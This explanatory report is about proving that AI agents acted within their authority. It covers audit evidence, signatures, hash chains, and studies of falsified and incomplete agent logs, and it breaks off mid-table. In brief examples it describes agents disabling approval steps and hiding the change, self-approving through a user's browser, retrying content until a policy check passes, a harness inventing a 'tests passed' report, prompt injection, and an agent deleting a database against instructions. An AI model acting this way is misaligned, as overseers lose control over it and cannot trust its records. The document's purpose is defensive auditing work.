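# How to prove that an AI agent acted within its authority

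## What has to be proved, and to whom

An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to choose actions and takes them through tools, for instance by sending email, making payments or changing code. The operator, which is the organisation that deploys and runs the agent, usually keeps a log of those actions. A log can show what the agent did, but showing that someone had allowed it requires separate evidence. A verifier is a third party who asks for that evidence, such as an auditor, a customer, a regulator or a court. Verifiers were usually not there when the agent acted, so they have to work from records that others kept.

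*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented case to show the difficulty. A firm runs a document agent, which summarises the papers in a folder and can email documents. The firm says that a person approves every email before it goes to an outside address. On 6 March 2026, the agent emails an attachment to a press address. The agent's log shows the email and a confirmation in the chat interface under a user's account. The mail gateway, through which every external email must pass, logged the delivery. But the firm's authorization server, which issues and records permissions, holds no permission that covers this email, so it is unclear who allowed it.

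*Auditable Agents* (2026) opens with a similar case. Nian, Yuan and colleagues imagine an agent that reads customer records and emails someone on an employee's behalf. A day later, the recipient complains that the email disclosed information that should have stayed inside the company. They argue that in most deployed systems, nobody could then say with confidence what happened, whether it complied with policy, or who was responsible.

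### How an agent acts, and who can write it down

The model inside an agent only produces output. A surrounding program, the harness, gives it the user's instructions and a list of tools. To send an email, the model returns a structured request, known as a tool call, that names the tool and fills in the recipient, the text and the attachment. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer's code, or in some cases Anthropic's servers, runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which may then request another. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the harness of the company's coding agent as the part that provides this loop and the execution logic.

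Effect-setting arguments are the details that determine what an action does, such as the recipient, the amount or the file. A different party can record them at each step.

| Step | Who can write a record | What the record can hold |
|---|---|---|
| A user sets the task | The harness or its chat interface | The instruction, the account, the time |
| The model proposes a tool call | The harness; the company that serves the model | The tool and its arguments |
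| Someone permits the call | The authorization server; or only the chat interface | A permission with its limits; or only a click |
| The harness makes the call | The harness | The call and the result it got back |
| The service carries it out | The mail gateway; the recipient's mail server | The delivery, the recipient, the attachment |

The harness appears in most of these rows, and its log can be very detailed. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a modern harness records the prompts, the model's reasoning and replies, and every tool call with its arguments and results. A record of what happened in the session does not necessarily show what the agent was permitted to do, so *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, rates logging methods separately on whether they capture granted permissions and access scopes.

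Zhao and colleagues point out that, by default, nothing outside the agent's own log records each action. A gateway can keep an independent record of the same events, meaning one written by a system that neither the agent nor the team running it controls.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) arranges the parties that hold authority in layers: the human user, the operator, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the downstream services. Each is a principal, meaning that its identity, authority or duties matter to whether the action was proper. Legitimate authority starts with the human, within the operator's rules, and should narrow each time one layer hands work to the next. A user can ask for something the operator forbids, and an operator can connect tools that a particular user has no right to use.

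### Capability, permission and authority

The document agent is capable of emailing the press because it has a tool for sending email and can fill in any address. It also has technical permission, since the firm's configuration doesn't restrict the recipient's domain and the mail system accepts the call. But its authority covers only what a principal has actually allowed it to do, and this task involved one outside lawyer.

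*ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for robots, distinguishes capability from permission with a medical example. A machine that can administer medication keeps that ability wherever it goes, but whether it is allowed to do so in a given clinic depends on the clinic, its patients, its regulator and the available supervision. In Shajari's *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), authority can also shrink while access stays the same. The principal sets the agent's maximum authority, and how much of it is in force depends on current evidence about the agent and its surroundings. A trading agent tested in calm markets might lose the right to trade unsupervised during a crash, even though its model, tools and credentials have not changed.

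Authority here means what a principal has permitted, but the word has other senses that can mislead. Specialists in capability security, a branch of computer security, use it for the effects an actor can cause. In Nicol's mailing-list thread *Permity* (2026), Alan Karp gives the example of a web page whose visitor has no permission to read the file on the server but has the authority to see its contents, because the server reads and displays the file. In the legal sense explained in Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024), an agent's act can bind a principal when an outsider reasonably believed, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent could act for the principal. A company might therefore have to honour an action that, according to its own records, nobody permitted.

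### What a verifier asks

A verifier checking the press email has to answer five largely separate questions: whether the agent sent it, whether someone had granted authority beforehand, whether the email fell within that grant, whether the required review took place, and whether anything is missing from the records.

The agent's log and the gateway's log both record that the email went out, so that fact is easy to establish here. The case fails because there is no proof of a grant, which is a recorded permission, issued before the action, that names who may do what and within which limits. The chat interface recorded a confirmation that looks like a grant, but the interface is part of the agent's own software, and its entry shows only that an event occurred under somebody's account. Zhao and colleagues cite a draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the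 internet's technical standards. Under that draft, such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and need a link to a grant from the authorization server.

Even a genuine grant may not cover the action in question. Many systems express permissions as scopes, and Surapani and colleagues note that a scope such as "email.send" doesn't name the recipient, the content or the task. A verifier who finds it knows that the agent was allowed to send email for this user, but not whether it was allowed to send this document to this newspaper.

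A verifier also has to establish what authority was in force when an action took effect, and a record of the earlier decision to allow it does not show this. Shajari describes an order that an agent had authority to place when the order joined a queue. Before a worker program submits the order, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit. The worker treats the order as approved and executes it, although the agent's authority has lapsed without anyone editing a policy.

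It is hard to tell from a log how an action was reviewed. Nian and colleagues extend their example to a hypothetical log that shows a database query and then an email, but leaves out that a policy check blocked a first version, that the agent retried with altered content, and that a person approved the second attempt. Nobody reading that log could tell whether the email was ordinary or one that the agent had reworked until it got through. Even a log that includes the approval cannot show what the approver understood.

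To describe the problem of missing records, Zhao and colleagues borrow a distinction from the international auditing standards between occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (every event that happened is in the record). Checking entries one by one tests occurrence, but testing completeness requires something to compare the log with. Nian and colleagues point out that when a log contains no approval step, the gap could mean that nobody approved or that nobody recorded the approval, and they treat telling the two apart as an open problem.

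### Five kinds of evidence

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, sort the evidence by the claim it can support. Applied to the document agent, their distinctions come out like this:

- Identity evidence concerns who or what the agent is. An example is the credential with which the document agent identifies itself to the authorization server.
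- Delegation evidence shows that a principal passed authority to the agent: a token, say, that lets it send email on behalf of one employee.
- Authorization evidence is about a single request. It would show that this attachment, going to this recipient at this time, satisfied the firm's policy.
- The gateway's entry for the delivered message is execution evidence, which supports a claim about what was actually done.
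- Audit evidence lets someone trace the history later. The firm's preserved logs serve this purpose if a shared identifier links their entries for the same email.

The authors write the gaps between these as failures of implication. With A for the agent, U for the user, κ for the power that the user delegates and q for a concrete request:

AuthN(A) ⇏ AuthZ(q)

Delegate(U, A, κ) ⇏ AuthZ(q)

Knowing which agent made a request does not establish that the request was authorized, and neither does knowing that a user delegated a power to that agent. This is because a request, as defined here, includes the action, the resource, the circumstances, the policy version and the time, and a general delegation leaves most of these unspecified.

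The harness can also execute a different request from the one that the authorization check approved. The paper proposes a zero-knowledge proof for the authorization step, which is a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. It states clearly that the two requests can still differ even when that proof is valid. Showing that they match takes evidence from the moment of execution.

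This classification is more useful than ranking records from weak to strong, because a perfect record of one kind does not make up for a missing record of another. The firm could have perfect identity and execution evidence for the press email and still be unable to show that anyone permitted it.

### Hashes, signatures and hash chains

Most of the stronger forms of evidence depend on two cryptographic tools. The first, a hash function, turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and with a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly find two different files that share one. For the document agent, the mail gateway computes the hash of every attachment it delivers. If a grant includes the hash of the approved file, a verifier can compare the two hashes to learn whether the delivered file was the approved one.

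A digital signature ties data to a key. The signer has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may know. As NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) describes the usual procedure, the signer first hashes the message m and then applies the private key:

signature = Sign(private key, H(m))

Anyone who has the message, the signature and the public key can verify the signature. If the check succeeds, the holder of the private key signed the message and nobody has altered it since. The recipient can show the result to a third party, so signatures suit a verifier who was not present. The proof depends on the private key staying secret, which NIST makes the signer's responsibility.

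A valid signature does not show that the signed statement is true. Under *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), the web's standard for signed digital credentials, verification establishes that a credential is authentic and current, but whoever relies on it must still decide whether to believe the issuer's claims. If a harness signs the sentence "the user approved this email", the signature verifies whether or not the user approved anything. A date inside the signed text is also only the signer's claim, which is a serious limit when the question is whether permission came before the action.

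A hash chain protects the order and content of a log. Each entry e contains the hash of the entry before it, so that for entry number i

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Suppose someone edits the second of three entries. Its hash changes, but the third entry still contains the old hash, and the mismatch exposes the edit. However, whoever controls the whole log can edit the second entry and then recompute everything after it, which produces a new chain with no mismatch. A checkpoint protects against this by having an outside party hold a copy of the latest hash from some earlier moment, which a rewritten chain will not match.

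Chains and signatures of this kind protect integrity, the property that nobody has changed the entries since they were written. They can't reveal an event that was never recorded. If the harness had never logged the press email, the chain would still have been unbroken and every signature would have verified.

### Who might game the evidence

How far a record can be trusted depends on who might have wanted to falsify it and whether they could. The agent itself might be one such party. Surapani and colleagues assume only that models are unreliable judges of what they may do, not that they are malicious. In their view, the authorization system should therefore examine a model's output but never treat it as the authorization decision. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) raises the case of an agent with access to its own controls, which can switch off an approval requirement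 and then omit the change from the record.

A compromised harness is worse because every tool call passes through it, and it usually writes the log and may hold the signing key. It can get approval for one email, send a different one, and then sign a log entry that describes the approved one and will pass every check.

The operator has the plainest motive to tamper with the records, because its own liability after an incident may depend on them. Zhao and colleagues assume in their formal model that the agent and the team running it may leave actions out of the log but never invent any. A verifier in a dispute may not want to accept that assumption. In their fictional firm, one internal department exports the authorization server's log and another exports the gateway's. Those records are independent of the team that runs the agent, so they help a manager who wants to check on that team. They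 are much less useful to a court that suspects the whole firm, because the same employer controls all three logs, including the agent's, and could, for example, add a backdated grant.

An outside service can also collude. A supplier might confirm work it never did, or drop an entry at the operator's request. Zhao and colleagues exclude this by assuming that independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them, and Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández similarly assume that their adversary cannot compromise the gateway. Both assumptions are reasonable starting points, but the resulting guarantees hold only as far as the verifier trusts the second writer.

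Some attackers influence what the agent does without tampering with the evidence. Surapani and colleagues list, among others, an outsider who plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read, a tool supplier who misdescribes what a tool does, and an insider who hands out credentials that are too broad. One result is what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. If the document agent had a grant to email anyone, and a sentence hidden in one of its documents led it to email the press, all the logs would be accurate and the signatures valid. The records would show an action that the wording of the grant allowed, even though the person who issued the grant never meant to allow it.

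## Which records can settle a claim about authority

The firm that runs the document agent says that "a person approves every external email". A verifier can't test this claim because it doesn't specify what counts as approval, which emails it covers or where to find the approvals. Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it, and the rule for deciding. The claim must also name who writes each record, and the verifier must be able to obtain the records. A claim such as "our agent is safe" specifies none of these things, so it isn't auditable, whatever the logs contain.

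Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for auditors who vouch for statements other than financial accounts, the auditor asks before taking the job whether suitable criteria exist and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained. Zhao and colleagues borrow that structure but leave out how large an error must be before it matters, how to sample, and how independent the auditor must be, so their verdicts are not professional assurance opinions.

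### The claim about March

The firm's sentence can be made auditable by rewriting it as a claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March complied with a policy called P-7.

| Element | Entry for the March claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3. Each email with an attachment sent outside the firm must fall within a grant from the authorization server that names its recipient and the hash of its attachment. A signed-in person must approve the grant before sending. |
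| Actions and period | The agent's emails to outside addresses that carried an attachment, from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent writes the agent log. The authorization server writes the grant log, which the identity team supplies. The mail gateway writes the delivery log, which the IT department supplies. |
| Decision rule | The delivery log, if complete for March, shows which emails went out. The grant log should hold a grant for each. |

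The new claim is narrower than the old one. It covers only emails with attachments, although the text of an email can disclose as much as an attached file. One approval can also cover a batch of documents for the same recipient. An operator could draft a claim so narrow that the records easily support it, so a customer still has to judge whether it covers what matters to them. But fixing the claim in advance stops the operator from choosing the policy version or the dates after seeing which emails would fail.

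The wording of the policy also limits what any record can settle. P-7 refers to recipients and hashes, which a program can compare. But a rule that the agent "discloses no identifying information" depends on what a text means, which a program can't determine from a log field. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, examined this problem in the American privacy rule for health data. They judged that a program could settle every elementary condition in 17 of the rule's 84 clauses about transmitting information, and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. A person must judge some of the other conditions, such as whether a hospital believes a death was suspicious.

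### Three verdicts

A verifier who applies the decision rule can reach one of three verdicts:

- Contradicted: the records establish that an authentic action within the claim's scope violated the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as a grant, the log in which it would have appeared must have no gaps for the relevant period.
- Supported: there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions conforms.
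- Undecidable: neither of these holds. The verifier then names the record that is missing.

Nian and colleagues used "undecidable" for single actions, and Zhao and colleagues extend the term to claims about many actions. The idea is older than AI agents. Garg and colleagues treated each elementary statement as true, false or unknown according to an audit log. Their program checks as much of a policy as the log allows and returns the rest as a "residual policy", to be checked when more information arrives. An undecidable verdict on the March claim is also provisional, because a recovered log could still settle it.

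### The email case in five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues invented the records in this case for teaching and ran no agent. The case shows how the rule works, but they say it "measures nothing", so it can't show how often a verifier would reach each verdict with real logs.

In State A, the verifier has only the agent's configuration. It lists a tool for sending email, with no limit on the recipient's domain, and includes an approval step. This proves that the agent could email anyone, but a configuration doesn't record which emails were sent, so the verifier can't decide the March claim. An operator who answers a question about approvals with a screenshot of the approval setting offers the same kind of evidence.

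State B concerns an email labelled tx-19. On 4 March at 10:02:11, the authorization server logged that a user named Alvarez had approved a grant for one recipient and one attachment hash. The agent's log entry, three seconds later, refers to that grant. At 10:02:15 the gateway logged delivery to the same recipient, along with an attachment hash that it had computed itself and that matched the one in the grant. The three records were written separately and agree, so this email met P-7. Proving the March claim still requires the same result for every other email in scope.

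State C consists of tx-23, the email to the press address. It has a chat confirmation and a delivery record, but the agent's log lists no grant for it. If the authorization server's log is complete for the period when someone could have issued a grant, and it contains no matching grant, then tx-23 violated P-7, which is enough to contradict the whole March claim. This would show only that the email lacked a grant, and Alvarez may well have meant to send the document.

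In State D, the agent's entry for tx-31 names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records. The authorization server's log for that hour was lost during a storage migration. No surviving record contains the required grant, but the grant may have existed, so the email is undecidable. This is consistent with Nian and colleagues' result that one missing field can prevent a verdict, however much else the log contains. The same loss could change the verdict in State C. P-7 requires only that approval come before sending, so if the lost hour preceded the press email, the lost log might have contained the grant that seemed to be missing.

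In State E, the agent's log passes every cryptographic check, with valid signatures and an unbroken hash chain. But the gateway recorded four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, and the log lists only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route the log does not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The authorization server holds no grant matching the fourth email, but the verdict on it is undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

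Operators have an awkward incentive to lose records, because keeping honest ones can get them a worse verdict. The gateway delivered both the press email and the fourth email in State E, and neither has a grant. The main difference is that the agent's own log has an entry for the press email, which establishes that the agent sent it. If the harness had dropped that entry, the press email would have been undecidable, like the fourth email. Losing the grant log would have had the same effect.

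Zhao and colleagues' recommendations reduce this advantage. They want auditors to report a lost log as a failure, separately from the verdict. They also recommend that the gateway record which program sent each email and check for a grant before delivering it. If the gateway recorded the program, the firm could no longer use a shared account to conceal the sender. They leave open who should bear the uncertainty when the records don't show what happened. A customer could settle this in a contract by treating a missing record as a breach.

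### Why identical records cannot support a claim

These verdicts come from a small formal model. In this model, the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may omit actions from its own records but never invents any. Independent writers, such as the gateway, are accurate, and the audited party cannot alter or forge their records. If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval.

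A "world" is one possible history of the period, including all its records, that fits these assumptions. A decision rule is sound if it answers "supported" only in worlds where the claim holds, and "contradicted" only in worlds where it fails. Write R(w) for the records that the rule reads in world w, and V for its verdict. The "same records" lemma concerns two worlds with R(w₁) = R(w₂), where the claim holds in w₁ and fails in w₂. The proof takes three steps:

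1. The rule reads the same records in both worlds, so it must return the same verdict: V(R(w₁)) = V(R(w₂)).
2. "Supported" would be wrong in w₂, where the claim fails. "Contradicted" would be wrong in w₁, where it holds.
3. A sound rule can return neither, which leaves only "undecidable".

Suppose that in w₁ the agent sends two emails, a and b, both with valid grants. In w₂ it also sends c, which has no grant, and leaves c out of its log. The agent's log lists only a and b in both worlds, so a verifier who reads only that log can't tell which world produced it. The gateway's log differs between the two worlds because it records c in w₂. That entry proves that c was sent and, combined with a complete grant log that contains no grant for c, contradicts the claim that the agent acted within its authority.

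### Three conditions for support

Zhao and colleagues derive three conditions from the lemma, and a claim that fails any one of them cannot reach "supported".

The first is coverage by an independent record. Suppose the agent could always have taken one more forbidden action without changing any record that the audited party does not control. Take any world in which the claim holds, add such an action, and let the audited party leave it out of its log. The claim is now false, but the verifier sees the same records as before, so the lemma rules out support. The verifier needs evidence that would have been different if the extra action had happened. Financial auditors look for such evidence by tracing outside sources, such as third-party confirmations, into the company's books. For the document agent, the verifier compares the two logs in both directions. Tracing entries from the agent's log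 to the gateway's shows whether the recorded emails were sent, and tracing them the other way shows whether the agent's log left any out.

Authorization must also cover the arguments that determine an action's effect. If a policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the file, an independent record has to show approval of that recipient and that file. Otherwise, the same records could exist even if nobody gave the approval. Assuming that the audited party never invents actions doesn't rule this out, because an approval is someone else's act, and the model allows the agent's log to contain a false one. An independent record that omits even one of the required values is also insufficient. If a grant names the lawyer but no attachment, the user may have approved a different document.

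Companies have long handled payments in a similar way, with one person approving, another paying, and an independent record of the approval. The condition doesn't require a separate approval for every email, because a grant for a defined batch can be checked just as well. Zhao and colleagues warn that constant requests may lead people to approve out of habit.

A verifier has to test completeness separately from integrity, since signatures and hash chains can't reveal an email that the agent sent but never logged. An outside checkpoint doesn't help either if it covers only the entries that the agent submitted. The log would pass all these checks whether or not the agent had sent such an email, so passing them can't justify a verdict of "supported".

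Numbering log entries can expose some omissions. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes a recording architecture for multi-agent systems that places recorders outside the agents, at points such as tool calls, and numbers the entries on each channel consecutively. A jump from entry 42 to entry 44 then shows that entry 43 is missing. This works only on channels that have a recorder.

Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, offers a simple measure of coverage:

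C = M / N

N is the number of events that should have left a record, and M is the number of those events that have a valid record. N has to come from a source other than the log being tested. If the agent sent the fourth email in State E, the agent's log covers three of four emails, so C = 0.75. Taking N from that log would give three of three, or perfect coverage. Even with an independent N, Brömme does not treat C = 1 as proof of completeness, because the list of expected events may be incomplete.

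These conditions also apply to other common claims. To check the claim that "every external action is logged", a verifier needs an independent record to compare with the log, and still cannot exclude an action that avoided every recorded path. To check that "our logs are complete and tamper-proof", a verifier needs an outside checkpoint for integrity and a second record for completeness. Even then, Zhao and colleagues think "tamper-proof" cannot be proved, because the checks can reveal tampering but can't show that it is impossible.

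### One exception against a whole month

The press email alone was enough to contradict the March claim. Zhao and colleagues prove that this holds generally for policies that require a grant for each action. If the records show an action in scope, and a complete grant log contains no grant for it, the claim is false whatever the missing records contain. Even if the firm recovered every other missing log, the press email would still lack a grant.

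Supporting the claim takes much more work. The verifier must establish that the delivery log is complete for March and that it identifies the emails the agent sent. They must then match each of those emails to a grant that has the right recipient and hash and was approved before the email was sent. If the agent sent 500 such emails and the records match 499 to grants, with no evidence either way about the last, the claim is undecidable. The decision rule allows no unexplained emails, although a financial auditor might tolerate one unexplained item in 500.

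This follows from the word "every", which also affects when a claim can be settled. Garg and colleagues proved that, on a log that is complete up to a given moment, their method detects a breach of a "this must never happen" rule at the earliest possible time. Nobody can confirm that the agent kept such a rule until the period the claim covers has ended, which is one reason an auditable claim needs dates.

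### Where the assumptions can fail

An honest recorder can still mislead, so the model's assumption that independent writers are accurate does not always hold. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) reports measurements from a company that records hashes of public web pages. The company excluded 82 of 3,413 addresses because its tool might have read only part of the page. For 74 of these, the tool stopped at its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A hash of a truncated page is correct, and anyone can sign it, but it covers only the beginning of the page.

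If a mail gateway had a similar limit, its hash of a large attachment would not match the full-file hash in a valid grant, so an authorized email would look like a violation. If the authorization server also had that limit, two large files that differed only near the end would share a hash, and a grant for one would appear to cover the other. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state whether the observation finished, which population it came from and what it left out.

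The assumption that an approval from Alvarez's signed-in account is an act by Alvarez is weaker still. An agent that controls a user's browser might be able to click the approval button itself, and the authorization server would then accurately record an approval from that account. P-7 rejects grants that an agent obtains on its own behalf, but this grant log would not show that the agent had done so.

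Harnesses can also invent entries. *HEARSAY* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed this by making a harness add false sentences to a log whose hash chain still verified. Dropping the assumption that the audited party never invents actions only adds possible worlds, so it cannot make support easier to reach, but it does weaken contradictions. The gateway's record proves that somebody sent the press email from the agent's account, but the proof that the agent sent it comes from the agent's own log. This matters little when the entry harms the party that wrote it, but more if several companies share an agent and one of them gains by shifting blame to another.

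Even when all the assumptions hold, the three conditions are necessary but not sufficient for support. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a gateway, which helps only if no action can bypass it. If the document agent also had a web browser, it could send a file through a webmail site, and the mail gateway would record nothing. To rule this out, the firm has to show that its network blocked such routes throughout March, which a configuration file exported in April does not establish.

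### DEMM-Bench

The email case illustrates a method but doesn't test it. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) addresses a related problem by measuring whether an agent system's records contain enough information to answer governance questions about one decision. It applies the approach of *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026), which assesses the evidence for each property of a decision separately. The benchmark targets what Solozobov calls the container fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a log, ledger or signed token is enough to answer a question just because it exists.

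The benchmark has 64 synthetic cases in eight kinds of record, including reasoning traces, signed delegation chains, provenance graphs and the logs of tool firewalls. There are eight families of questions:

- who acted
- on whose authority
- what the agent did, or went beyond
- which policy applied
- what the decision was based on
- which data or resources the agent touched
- which versions of the model, prompt and tools were in use
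- how strongly the evidence can be verified

Eight cases keep all their evidence. A program damages each of the other 56 in one of seven ways. It removes the delegation evidence, the policy records, the version information or links in the record, makes the identities conflict, or keeps only the final action or only the paperwork written afterwards. A case counts as sufficient only if it has all the evidence needed to answer the governance question, so only the eight complete cases pass.

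Solozobov compared five simple checks with a scorer that examines each property. A check "overclaims" when it classifies the evidence as sufficient even though something necessary is missing.

| Check | When it accepts a case | Accepted | Accepted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace present | A trace is linked to the decision | 56 of 64 | 48 |
| Schema present | A record has a valid format | 56 of 64 | 48 |
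| Ledger present | A signed, hash-chained or similar entry exists | 40 of 64 | 32 |
| Checklist | Four kinds of document are all present | 8 of 64 | 0 |
| Format-specific validator | The record passes the rules for its own kind | 8 of 64 | 0 |
| Property scorer | Every necessary property has sufficient evidence | 8 of 64 | 0 |

The trace and schema checks each overclaimed in 75% of cases, and the ledger check in 50%. A program that accepted everything would have overclaimed in 87.5%, so checking for a trace was only slightly better than accepting every case. All three checks missed the gaps that matter most for authority. Each accepted all eight cases with missing delegation evidence and all eight with missing policy records.

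The property scorer gave the same overall results as the checklist and the format-specific validator, which are much simpler. The scorer also identifies which property lacks evidence, but it judged only 56.25% of the properties correctly (288 of 512). It was right in half the cases about whose authority the agent acted on, and in a quarter of the cases about what the agent did or what limit it went beyond. A verifier who returns "undecidable" has to name the missing record, and this scorer would often identify the wrong one.

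The percentages also depend on how Solozobov built the benchmark. The 75% comes from the trace check failing in six of the seven damaged conditions, with eight cases in each. A different mix of cases would give a different figure, so the 75% doesn't measure how often real records fall short. A fixed set of rules, rather than human judges, determined the correct answers. Solozobov reports perfect agreement between two passes of those rules, which confirms that the program is consistent but not that auditors would agree with it.

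A separate experiment supports the finding about formats. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) made 164 faulty versions of three synthetic decision records and ran a format check on them. The check rejected all 51 that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the scope were blank. Even a complete, authentic document may provide evidence on only one of the points a verifier needs to check. According to *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026), a chain of delegated permissions is evidence that somebody passed on authority, but it does not establish that anyone logged the action or that the work was finished.

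*Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) provides limited evidence about commercial formats. It examines one worked example from each of six formats, including those of Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. Solozobov was motivated by a July 2025 incident in which the coding assistant of the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to make such changes. The records might not show who had authorized the agent's work or under which policy, even though the deletion itself was obvious. Solozobov could fully reconstruct between 42.9% and 85.7% of the properties, depending on the example. Because one person classified a single example per format, the figures apply only to these examples and cannot be used to rank the products.

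DEMM-Bench leaves out the hardest part of the March claim. Each of its cases identifies the decision to examine, so no case completely hides that something happened. Zhao and colleagues describe a test that would do so, but they have not yet run it. They would plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete fields or whole records, and re-sign the shortened log. They would then count correct verdicts, correct answers of "undecidable" and false contradictions, and time each check.

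## Execution logs, plain and tamper-evident

When someone questions what an agent did, the operator usually starts by handing over its execution log. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), so far only an individual draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes a standard format for such logs. Each record identifies the agent, its software version and the session, and gives the time, the outcome (such as "success" or "denied") and the type of event. The seven types are a tool call, a tool's response, a decision, a delegation to another agent, an escalation to a person, an error, and a lifecycle event such as the start of a session.

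In this format, the press email would leave a tool-call record with the name of the email tool and a hash of the arguments. The draft requires hashing to keep personal data out of the log, so a verifier needs a copy of the email from elsewhere to learn who received it. The format has an optional field named "authorization", but Sharif's example values are "bearer_token", "api_key" and "mutual_tls", which are ways for a program to gain access to a service. They would show how the agent got into the mail system, but not whether anyone had allowed it to write to a newspaper. An operator could fill in every required field correctly for an email that nobody permitted.

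Under the draft's first version, a harness could write all its records after the event and still conform, even if no policy check could have stopped the agent. The current version adds a field for whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action. For high-risk systems, it also requires an entry before any action that changes something outside the system. An entry that was really written before the email is evidence that some decision preceded it. However, the recorder fills in this field itself, so a harness can write "pre_execution" in an entry it creates a minute after the email has gone.

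Sharif allows an agent to write its own records if no outside authority has certified its identity. For agents with a certified identity, Sharif recommends that a separate component write the records and sign them with its own key, which few harnesses come close to doing.

### When the harness is the only writer

Dai and colleagues audited the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. None kept such a record, though three kept an append-only log that the framework wrote about itself. The researchers used a language model to judge the code and required it to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company gave the same verdict on 15 of the 16 frameworks and also passed none. Human annotators rechecked a sample of the wider audit, but none of these verdicts.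 The audit excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

Any of these frameworks could easily add a hash chain. To test what that would achieve, Dai and colleagues added one to aider, a coding assistant, and modified the program to falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's first reply. In another 14 it added a paragraph in which the agent appeared to report that it had rerun all the tests and that they had passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. It was working correctly, because nobody had changed an entry after the harness wrote it. Zhao and colleagues prove that such checks cannot show that a log is complete.

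Harnesses also lose log entries when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, or includes an argument that the harness doesn't accept, SWE-agent rejects the reply and requests another. It saves neither the reply nor the rejection. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model, SWE-agent dropped calls in 19 of 28 runs, and the saved logs were missing 37 of the 412 tool calls the model sent.

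Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. The logs with missing calls looked orderly and complete. Nearly all the missing calls were ones that SWE-agent had refused to run, so the gaps mostly concern attempts rather than completed actions. Attempts still matter to a verifier who wants to know whether an agent tried something forbidden before doing something allowed.

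### What a careful reader notices

Dai and colleagues tested whether close reading can reveal a false log. They used logs from five coding harnesses, each of which had run Claude Sonnet 5 on 14 software tasks. In copies of 115 logs, they made one change each by removing an entry, inventing one, or rewording one, for example so that a failed test appeared to have passed. They refined the changes until a strong model that saw both versions side by side could not reliably pick out the altered one. Each reader then saw a single version and judged whether someone had altered it.

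| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Clean logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five unaltered logs. The human readers did worst on rewordings, noticing 7 of 28, compared with 16 of 46 omissions and 19 of 41 inventions. Claude and DeepSeek could not reliably spot a missing reply either. When asked whether aider's logs were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. Newer models may read more closely, but no reader can find an omission if an honest run could have produced the same log.

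The wording of the question also mattered. Claude repeated the invented paragraph about the tests as the agent's own report in all 14 cases when asked only what had happened, but flagged the paragraph in all 14 when asked whether the log was faithful.

The same readers were good at explaining the runs. With the logs, the three models correctly named the software fault in 74% to 91% of cases, compared with 17% or less when they had only the final code. Someone reading their explanations could easily believe that they had also verified the log. The models also overestimated the share of their evidence that rested on more than the agent's word, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

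### A second record outside the harness

A harness has to call the model and act on its environment, whatever it writes in its log, so Dai and colleagues put recorders at both points. A proxy between the harness and the model stores every request and reply, while a monitor on the machine records every process that starts and every file that changes. The entries go into a ledger outside the harness, and a public timestamping service dates the latest one.

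A program then compares the ledger with the harness's log. Anything only in the ledger was omitted from the log, and anything only in the log was invented or reworded. The program needs a short rule for each log format to split the log into comparable pieces, and a list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself, such as an error message.

On the 28 falsified aider runs, this comparison exposed every falsehood. The larger tests used logs that the program had never processed before:

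| Test | Alterations found | Clean logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
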